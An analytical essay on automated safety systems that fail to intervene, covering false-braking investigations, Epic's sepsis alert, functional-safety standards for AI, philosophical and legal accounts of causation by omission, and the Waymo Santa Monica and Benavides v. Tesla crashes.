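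The formula also does not account for who is harmed by each kind of error. A car's occupants feel every false stop and complain to the manufacturer, but a pedestrian the car fails to detect is usually not a customer. A company that listens only to its customers will therefore tend to set the threshold for intervening too high.

The most serious omission is that people switch off a system that gives too many false alarms. Suppose a cautious design misses 10 percent of real dangers and nobody switches it off, while a more sensitive one misses only 5 percent but leads one user in ten to switch it off. Across all users, including those who switch it off, the sensitive design misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent. It therefore misses more dangers on the road than the cautious design, although it misses fewer on the test track. A manufacturer that knows how many customers switch the system off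 should use the 14.5 percent figure.

### False braking on American roads

NHTSA has investigated several kinds of vehicle for braking with nothing in the way. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the largest set of complaints, which was about Teslas. Two other investigations were still open when NHTSA published *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), on Daimler trucks, and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), on two Honda models. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* covers a bigger Honda case.

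| Vehicles | Number under investigation | Reports or complaints | Crashes reported | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Upgraded, October 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | Upgraded, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded, January 2025 |

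The number of complaints is a poor guide to the danger. Tesla drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA identified no collisions, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the hazard appeared low, but it did not rule out a defect, just as it had not when it closed its first Autopilot case. The cars' cruise control caused the braking, not their automatic emergency braking, so the case is not evidence of how well the emergency system was tuned.

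There were far fewer reports about the trucks, but 13 involved an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. NHTSA also found that three versions of a system called Detroit Assurance were all failing at similar rates, while a different system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same truck models. This suggests that Daimler could have reduced false braking, unless OnGuard has a lower rate because it misses more real dangers.

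In April 2026 NHTSA asked Daimler for the evidence that could settle this. *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asks for any design requirement for the false-positive rate and for the system's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the real dangers a system catches against the false alarms it raises at each possible threshold. Daimler must also disclose the thresholds themselves, how a driver can override the braking, and how it compared the system with competitors' products. Someone investigating a missed intervention would want the same documents.

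Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. But according to NHTSA, many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the fault or told them it was normal. If the braking is normal, owners cannot get it repaired, and the obvious remedy is to switch the system off.

These are counts of reports, and nobody has compared them with the number of crashes that the same systems prevented. They show that false braking can hurt people, but not that any manufacturer chose the wrong threshold. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, argues against making the technology compulsory and describes a truck that jackknifed on an icy road when the brakes came on by themselves. That harm is real, but the argument also leaves out the crashes that the technology prevents.

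### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals face this trade-off with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

A 2021 study tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, and raised alerts on 18 percent of all stays, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute. About 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that staff would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one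 who would develop sepsis within four hours.

Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold low. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold, "reducing false positives", would suit doctors and nurses. Raising the threshold would address the complaint about false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of patients the model missed.

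Some of the model's correct alerts may also have given doctors little new information. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once they think a patient may have sepsis, and an alert that follows those orders still counts as a success.

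The 2021 figures no longer apply to hospitals that have updated. Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals across 95 organisations. But more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan results. If one of them misses a patient with sepsis, its managers will struggle to argue that nobody could have known of the risk.

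Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each system so that the new version caught 60 percent of cases. The researchers chose that figure, so it does not mean that sensitivity has risen from 33 percent to 60 percent. The fair comparison is at equal sensitivity, where 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent of those flagged by the old one. The new version is clearly better, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

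The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients even with the software working correctly. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who had met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 percent of cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42 percent of cases there, though doctors may well have recognised many of these patients without it.

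*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the new version, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. The model caught 62 percent of sepsis cases and raised six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers judged every prediction separately, as a nurse on the ward would experience them, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

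Hospitals often cope by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's predictions of who was about to develop sepsis became hardly better than chance. An early false alert can silence a later correct one. A hospital that mutes alerts in effect takes its safety system out of service for part of each day, and it should measure what it misses during those hours.

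An alert that misses four cases in ten falls far short of integrity level 1, which allows at most one in ten. It may still be worth having if nurses and doctors keep checking patients themselves. When it misses someone, it is most useful to ask whether the hospital knew the miss rate, told its staff, and kept those checks going.

Such alerts are popular, but it is less certain that they save lives. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites an analysis of 22 studies in which emergency departments with alert systems had 19 percent lower mortality. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 NHS patients, found that, after allowing for existing trends, deaths fell significantly at two of the three hospital trusts that introduced screening tools.

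Most of this evidence does not come from randomised trials, and some of it is easy to misread. One prominent study found 18.7 percent lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff had confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts, and both affect survival anyway. Of the randomised trials collected in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, one found lower mortality and another found no material effect. Alerts probably help in some hospitals, but a hospital cannot assume they will help its own patients.

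### Why learned software fits the arithmetic poorly

The failure-on-demand formula suits a part that breaks at random, stays broken until it is tested, and works again after repair. Learned software, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules an engineer wrote, does not wear out. Its errors are systematic: the same input to the same version will normally produce the same mistake. A yearly proof test would give the same result as the year before. RVS makes a similar point about software in general, describing the measure in IEC 61508 as "primarily oriented towards hardware".

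Alternatively, testers can estimate the miss rate by running the software on many examples. If it handles 300 independent cases without a miss, they can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. But these estimates hold only if the test cases resemble the dangers the system will face in use, and they often don't.

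Learned systems tend to fail in clusters. If a car's software misses 1 percent of pedestrians overall but half of those it encounters in fog, the average greatly understates the risk to someone crossing a foggy road. Clustering also makes back-up systems less effective. Two independent detectors that each miss 1 percent of pedestrians would both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 encounters. If fog accounts for 1 percent of encounters and causes both detectors to fail together half the time, they would both miss at least 50 pedestrians in 10,000.

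The sepsis models show the same pattern. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A reliable warning would be most valuable at those hospitals. An investigator should therefore ask what the miss rate was in the conditions of the accident, and whether anyone had measured it.

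Updates add another difficulty, because a test result applies only to the version tested. NHTSA found that some of the unwanted braking in the Tesla complaints coincided with the company's switch away from radar in mid-2021. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and complaints later dwindled. An update that reduces false braking might do so by raising the threshold for braking, so whoever approves one should check that it has not also increased missed interventions.

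### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have recognised the problem but have not finished addressing it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI used inside a safety function, AI in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and AI used to design safety functions. Nemko, a certification company, stresses in its *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the report offers guidance without mandatory requirements. A company that ignored the report has not broken a rule, though an investigator may fairly ask why it did so.

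A fuller specification, TS 22440, is in preparation, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's standards body, shows that the guidance will cover the same three uses. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has published PAS 8800, which connects AI development to ISO 26262, the existing standard for electronic safety systems in cars.

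Guarding AI with a conventional safety function is the option that lets engineers keep using their existing failure calculations. If learned software schedules the deliveries at a fuel depot, a float switch can still close the valve when the tank is full, and engineers can calculate how often the switch will fail whatever the software does. This works where a simple sensor can measure the danger, such as a level, a pressure or a speed. No simple sensor recognises a pedestrian in the dark, so a car that brakes for pedestrians has to rely on software whose miss rate its manufacturer can only estimate, with a separate estimate for each version and set of conditions.

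## Whether an intervention would have prevented the harm

A safety system's failure can violate every standard and still not change the outcome. If a car's automatic brakes failed to come on when they should have, but the car would have hit the pedestrian just as hard even if they had worked, the manufacturer did not cause the injury, though it may still have to answer to a regulator.

Under the but-for test, a court usually asks whether the harm would still have happened without the defendant's act. With an omission, there is no act to remove, so the court asks whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had performed the missing act. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) describes this as a simple modification of the test.

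Whether an intervention would have prevented the harm depends on which intervention is meant, because a car can brake early or late, gently or hard. The sensible choice is the intervention that the duty required. Suppose a regulation requires automatic braking for pedestrians only up to 45 mph, and the car was doing 62. A claimant who relies on the regulation will lose, because a car could comply with it without braking at that speed. The claimant may win by arguing instead that any reasonable design would brake at 62 mph, because the comparison is then with a differently designed car.

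An obstacle nobody knew about can also mean that an intervention would not have prevented the harm. *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) describes a man on a beach who decides not to swim out to a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. He is responsible for not trying, but not for the death. Similarly, if a car had already lost its grip on ice, the crash can't be blamed on the brakes staying off.

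### A braking calculation

Suppose a car is travelling at 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, towards a person crossing the road, and its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

27.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres

If braking begins only 40 metres away, the car cannot stop in time, but it will be going much more slowly when it arrives:

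impact speed = √(27.7² − 2 × 7 × 40) ≈ 14.4 metres per second, or 32 mph

| Distance at which braking begins | Impact speed | Kinetic energy removed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 0 mph | 100% |
| 50 m | 18 mph | 91% |
| 40 m | 32 mph | 73% |
| 30 m | 42 mph | 55% |
| 20 m | 49 mph | 36% |
| 10 m | 56 mph | 18% |
| Never | 62 mph | 0% |

Each metre of braking removes the same amount of energy, so a car loses speed slowly at first and then quickly. At 62 mph, the car covers 15 metres in about half a second. If braking starts that much later, a car that would have just stopped in time instead hits someone at 32 mph.

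A pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 32 mph than at 62. The but-for test should therefore concern the injury, not just the collision. A manufacturer that proves the crash was unavoidable has not yet answered the claim, because late braking might have left the victim with a broken leg instead of killing her. Ryan Conmy and colleagues treat braking that only lowers the impact speed as reducing risk. Uber gave up this benefit when it ruled out hard braking in crashes its software could not prevent.

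Braking also gives the pedestrian more time. A car that starts to brake 40 metres away takes about 1.9 seconds to arrive, compared with 1.4 seconds if it never brakes. In the extra half-second, a person walking at a normal pace moves about 60 centimetres further, which may take them out of the car's path. An expert who considers only the stopping distance can miss this.

### Where the comparison starts

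On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she ran into the road between two vehicles in a queue as the taxi approached at 17 mph. She had minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the taxi braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. In the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. On these figures, braking removed nearly nine-tenths of the taxi's kinetic energy before impact, compared with about a third in the modeled human case.

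Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), objected that a careful driver would have avoided the panic stop by slowing down during school drop-off or taking another route. He and Waymo could both be right, because Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears, with the car already going 17 mph, while his starts earlier.

The braking formula shows that slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes the same distance as stopping from just under 16 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same spot would have stopped before it reached her. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

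Starting the comparison earlier also creates a problem. If the taxi had driven faster since its last stop, it would have passed before the girl ran out, yet nobody would blame Waymo for failing to speed. Comparing the taxi to a slower car instead requires a reason, such as a duty to take extra care near a school. NHTSA said it would investigate whether the taxi had been cautious enough.

### Countless absent acts

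Driving faster is one of many things that would have prevented the collision. A fallen tree across the street or a passer-by catching the girl's arm would also have prevented it. If every absence that passes the but-for test is a cause, then the absence of each of these things is a cause. Sartorio calls a version of this the "Queen of England problem". If a plant dies because a neighbour broke a promise to water it, the Queen's failure to water it also passes the test.

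The usual answer is that norms determine which omissions count as causes. Beebee (2004) considers a definition under which an absence is a cause only if the harm depended on it and it was either abnormal or a breach of some moral, legal or other norm. In a variant Sarah McGrath proposed in 2005, the omitted act must be a normal way of preventing the harm (summarised in Vaassen 2022, *Absence and Abnormality*). The norm can apply to a device as well as a person, since alarm clocks ought to go off on time. Automatic brakes, unlike fallen trees, are a normal way to prevent a collision.

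Beebee accepts that such a definition matches how people talk, but objects that it makes causation depend on values. If two people disagreed about whether a drug company should have foreseen a side effect, they would also have to disagree about whether its failure to warn patients caused the patients' illness, even if they agreed on every physical event.

Counting only omitted acts that could easily have happened would avoid this, but it would also imply, absurdly, that a company so negligent that it was never likely to test its product could not cause harm by failing to test it. There is also no principled way to decide which acts could easily have happened.

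Beebee concludes that absences explain events without causing them. On this view, a plant can die because nobody watered it, even though the failure to water it did not cause its death. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* argues that there is too little reason to adopt such a view. Investigators don't need to settle this dispute, since on either view they can write that the car hit the pedestrian because its brakes stayed off.

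The choice of norm matters more in practice. When Uber's software held off braking in Tempe, it behaved normally by its specification but abnormally by the standard of a competent driver. An investigator who used only the specification might conclude that the software's inaction was not a cause of the crash.

Vaassen uses revolvers to show that a part can work exactly as its designer intended and still help cause a result by failing to block something. In some models, pulling the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases the catch that would hold it back. The gun fires because the catch does not block the hammer, but the catch would have blocked it only if the gun had malfunctioned.

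It is safer to work out which interventions would have prevented the harm before asking who had a duty to provide one. Stark points out that a duty to feed a cat does not alter the physical universe, so it cannot contribute physically to the cat's malnourishment. Stark still argues that some failures to intervene have to count as causes if causation is to be useful in criminal law, whereas the legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that omissions are "literally nothing at all" and so cause nothing.

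### When two failures overlap

The but-for test can also identify too few causes. In an example from Sartorio, a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Each decides to keep reading a magazine. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, so under the test neither worker's failure to press the button counts as a cause.

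Sartorio argues that both workers are still responsible for the explosion, because they jointly caused it by failing to press the buttons and each is responsible for that joint failure. Otherwise, each worker's wrongdoing would excuse the other's. But if an automatic mechanism was meant to press the second button and jammed, Sartorio thinks the remaining worker is responsible only for not trying.

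This distinction is hard to apply to real safety systems, because a mechanism usually jams as a result of something people did or failed to do. If the mechanism jammed because a contractor had skipped a test, the explosion again resulted from two people's failures.

Richard Wright's NESS test, a legal test for causation, handles such cases better. Like the definition that Porter and colleagues use, it counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The leak and one unpressed button are enough for an explosion, so each worker's omission counts as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with a mathematical definition of causation that also takes into account what is normal.

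### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn that mathematical approach into a score. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the cause became decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote scores 1/6. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

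If a driver and an automatic system both fail to brake, and either could have prevented the crash by braking, each omission scores 1. The scores need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total.

Suppose the driver was pressing the accelerator, as the driver in Katy appears to have done, and that this would have cancelled any automatic braking. The system's failure to brake is then decisive only if one other fact, the driver's input, also changes, so the system's omission scores 1/2.

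The driver's score depends on how the analyst describes the alternative. If the alternative is braking, the driver could have prevented the crash alone and scores 1. If it is only releasing the accelerator, the system would also have had to brake to prevent the crash, and the driver scores 1/2. The formula does not determine which description is right. Chockler and Halpern find the same sensitivity in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle. The child whose rock hits first scores 1/2 or 1, depending on how the analyst models the throws.

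The analyst also has to decide whose omissions matter before calculating anything, because the formula does not determine who had a duty to act. A passer-by who could have flagged the car down would also score 1 if the analyst included them in the model.

A court also cannot use the scores to divide damages. Suppose a tank has two level sensors, either of which can signal a valve to close, and all three parts fail. Preventing a spill would have required the valve and at least one sensor to work, so each of the three failures scores 1/2. The scores are equal even though the valve was essential and either sensor could have replaced the other.

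*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) offers an alternative that reflects this difference, based on the Shapley value, a method for dividing a total among players in a game. If the three parts are repaired one at a time, each part's share is the fraction of the six possible orders in which its repair is the one that makes the system work. The valve's repair does so in four orders and each sensor's in one, so the valve gets 2/3 and each sensor 1/6. These shares do add up to 1, but they still don't show who neglected the valve or whether anyone was at fault.

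The degree of responsibility is more useful for checking a design. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers who want a fault-tolerant system should make sure no component has a high degree of responsibility. Chockler adds in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. That is some evidence that it captures the ordinary idea of responsibility, though people's judgements can be wrong.

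### Blame and hindsight

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would have expected before acting, given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

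Suppose a manager postpones repairing software that sometimes fails to brake. The manager believes there is a 2 percent chance that the fault will be decisive in a fatal crash, and a 4 percent chance that it will score 1/2 in such a crash because the driver also overrides the brakes. The manager's blame is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2, or 0.04. If unread test reports put those chances at 20 and 10 percent, the blame based on what the manager should have believed is 0.25. If the log shows after a crash that the fault was decisive, the same calculation gives 1.

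Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these states of knowledge as relevant. The score of 0.04 also does not excuse the manager. A 4 percent chance of contributing to a death is too great a risk to take if the repair would have taken an afternoon, but the formula has no term for how much work the repair would take. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and acknowledge that moral judgements need both.

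Once people know that an event happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias pushes them towards the score of 1. English criminal law has a rule against this in gross negligence manslaughter cases. In *Winterton v Regina* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a court must judge knowledge and risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach".

Hindsight is legitimate in deciding causation, so an expert working out whether braking would have saved a pedestrian should use the full log and the post-mortem. But it is a mistake to judge fault the same way, by assuming that engineers should have foreseen an error because its consequences are now obvious. One safeguard is to give a reviewer sensor logs from several trips, each cut off before the critical moment, without saying which trip ended in a crash.

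Hindsight can also distort judgments about whether an intervention would have prevented the harm. Someone who knows where the danger was can easily imagine a rescue in which nothing else goes wrong.

### Proving what would have happened

Courts can accept the same estimate of what would have happened and still reach different results because they apply different standards of proof. Ceon Broughton supplied illegal drugs to his girlfriend and failed to get medical help when they made her ill. She died, and a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter. *Causation in homicide* (Rasiah, 2024) explains that the medical evidence put her chance of survival with help at 90 percent. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2020 because this did not prove that his failure was a significant cause of her death.

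The expert's figure left a "realistic possibility that she would not have lived", in the passage quoted by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2020). The court compared this to an operation with a 10 percent risk of death (quoted in Hancox, *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*). Doctors could call the patient's chances good, but nobody could be sure they would survive.

In a civil case, 90 percent would easily satisfy the balance of probabilities. If 100 people died in crashes involving a braking fault, and each would have had a 90 percent chance of surviving without it, the fault probably caused about 90 of the deaths. Under the criminal rule, however, a prosecutor with no other evidence could not prove that it caused any particular death.

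Physical evidence can sometimes provide the certainty that medical statistics cannot. If the car in the braking example should have started braking 100 metres away, doing so would have stopped it with 45 metres to spare. An expert could be sure that it would have stopped in time even if the road had offered only 60 percent of the expected grip.

A failure to warn is harder to assess than a failure to brake, because a warning helps only if somebody responds to it. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a driver would have reacted to an alarm in time, and a 70 percent chance that the driver's braking would then have prevented the injury. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 49 percent. A court that considers the steps one at a time could find causation proved even though the alarm probably would not have prevented the injury.

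Simulations can combine such uncertainties, but their results depend on their inputs. If the car in the braking example starts to brake 50 metres away, it stops in time if it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, but hits the pedestrian at 29 mph if it decelerates at 6. An expert who reports only the result for 7, an impact at 18 mph, hides the possibility that the car would have stopped in time. Waymo gave a single figure for its hypothetical human driver, with no range. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

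Comparisons with similar products can show what was feasible, but a rival's car may have different sensors and brakes, so a reconstruction in which it stops does not prove that the defendant's car would have stopped with its own system working properly. The Jeep that killed Vivian Varela allows a closer comparison, because its manufacturer sold the same model with automatic braking. Experts could test that version, though they would still need to establish how much it would have slowed at the Jeep's speed.

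## Dividing blame between the person and the manufacturer

When a driver's failure to brake and an automatic system's failure to brake both count as causes of a crash, a court may have to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla in August 2025. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, and the car had detected an obstacle ahead but did not brake.

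Nobody disputed that the driver was at fault, so the argument was about whether Tesla was also to blame. Tesla's appeal may change the percentages of blame, but the evidence behind them is unusually detailed.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes Card Sound Road, in Key Largo, as a two-lane rural road with no central divider and hardly any lighting. Pedestrians often used the road, and drivers often stopped beside it.

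The cruise control was limited to 45 mph because the road was not a highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. According to Marquette University Law School, he was on the phone trying to book a flight with an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The Tesla ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her. She died, and he survived with serious injuries.

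While McGee was reaching down, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn him about any of them or apply the emergency brakes. The court's order and Tesla's later account of the data give this sequence:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 seconds | A dashboard message tells McGee that cruise control will not brake while he presses the accelerator |
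| 20 seconds | From here on, the car continuously senses his hands on the wheel |
| About 11 seconds | A driver watching the road at 62 mph would have a clear view of the junction, 1,000 feet ahead |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot shuts itself off with a visual alert and gives no reason |

A car travelling at 62 mph covers about 46 metres in 1.65 seconds. If the Tesla had begun braking at 7 metres per second squared when Autopilot shut off, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph. Instead, it displayed a message to the driver, who was looking at the floor.

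McGee never pressed the accelerator more than a fifth of the way down, and Autopilot stays on at that level. In Katy, the driver appears to have pressed the pedal all the way. The parties in *Benavides* disputed whether McGee's lighter pressure had also cancelled the emergency braking. If it had, emergency braking could have helped only if McGee had lifted his foot or Tesla had designed the override differently.

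Tesla and the court also counted the warnings differently. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. According to the court's order, McGee received no alert between the cruise control message and the impact, although a footnote mentions the one that appeared when Autopilot shut off. Both counts could be roughly right if most of Tesla's alerts came more than 66 seconds before impact. In that case, McGee heard no alert in the last minute, when only an audible one was likely to reach him.

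McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he had to stay in control. But he also believed it would stop for a parked car. A person can know that watching the road is their job and still count on the machine as a backup.

McGee's record with the car was worse for Tesla. Autopilot shut itself off when a driver ignored too many warnings, which was called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart, and one came earlier on the trip that ended in the crash. He could get Autopilot back just by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla's systems recorded this misuse, but the company did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

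### Three features the car lacked

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, argued that the car's design was defective in three ways. After the trial, Tesla (2025) filed a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and replied to each argument in it.

The plaintiffs first complained that McGee could use Autopilot on Card Sound Road at all. As at Williston, the software let drivers use Autosteer on a road where the manual advised against it. The plaintiffs wanted geofencing, which uses a car's location to restrict a function to suitable roads. Tesla answered that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. The CT6 also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which gave Cadillac a special reason to restrict where the system could be used. Tesla said its own system followed lane markings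 and did not depend on maps.

That last point is weak, because the car already distinguished Card Sound Road from a highway when it limited the cruise control to 45 mph. Tesla could presumably have used the same information to keep Autopilot off. Its argument about causation is better, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. A driver who has to steer on a dark road has a strong reason not to reach for the floor, but nobody can prove that McGee would have acted on it.

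The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers with a camera. Tesla replied that only four cars on sale at the time did so, and that sensing hands on the wheel was normal practice for a system that required them there. It added that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the final 20 seconds, which it took as proof that he was in control. The same fact supports the plaintiffs at least as well. The car registered nothing wrong while he was looking for his phone, so sensing his hands was the wrong way to check his attention.

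A camera might have detected McGee looking down, but only an alert or some other response could have changed what he did next. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed a simpler remedy, which was to make drivers wait longer before using Autopilot again after a strikeout. Tesla called it speculation that this would have prevented the crash, but the judge let the jury decide. The longer wait was probably the plaintiffs' best argument, because it required no new hardware and Tesla already had the record of McGee's behaviour.

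The third missing feature was automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla had designed its emergency braking and collision warning to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and said every other manufacturer had done the same. NHTSA's test procedures at the time specified that a car should not warn about vehicles outside its lane. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode". Software in this mode collects data to help engineers develop future features, but it cannot brake or steer.

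A system can detect an object without being able to determine reliably when to brake for it. A car that braked for everything parked beside a road would be dangerous, and Tesla said the plaintiffs had offered no evidence to the contrary. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore acknowledged before trial that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. But the car had also detected that the road was about to end, which set the Tahoe apart from an ordinary roadside vehicle. A designer can also justify sounding a loud chime on weaker evidence than braking requires, because a false chime does much less harm than a false stop.

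### What the jury awarded

The jury found that the car was defective and that the defect was a legal cause of the crash. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's own losses at $70 million, according to the legal news site Exlitem. Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of that $129 million, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial.

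Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. An earlier trial over a fatal crash had ended in Tesla's favour, but the driver in that case had been drinking.

Tesla's liability depended as much on who was suing as on how the jury divided the fault. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have recovered nothing, so the same findings could have cost Tesla either $243 million or nothing.

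In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported. Its share of the compensation alone would have been less than that offer, but punitive damages brought the total to $243 million.

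### The dispute over the crash data

At trial the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or destroying data from McGee's car. They called three witnesses to testify only about this and told the jury in closing that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt", meaning that a company with nothing to fear would not have behaved that way.

Tesla gave a different account of the episode. It said that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that no relevant data was missing or corrupted, and that Judge Bloom had found before the trial that Tesla had not acted in bad faith and that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. During the trial she decided that the evidence had no bearing on punitive damages. But she refused to declare a mistrial or give the jury a corrective instruction, and she let the plaintiffs use the evidence to argue that the car was defective.

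Tesla's complaint about relevance is reasonable, because what a company does with data after a crash cannot change how safe the car was at the time. It can affect how far a jury should trust the company's version of events, which matters a great deal when the company holds the records. That is a good reason to let jurors hear about missing data, but not to increase a defendant's share of the fault.

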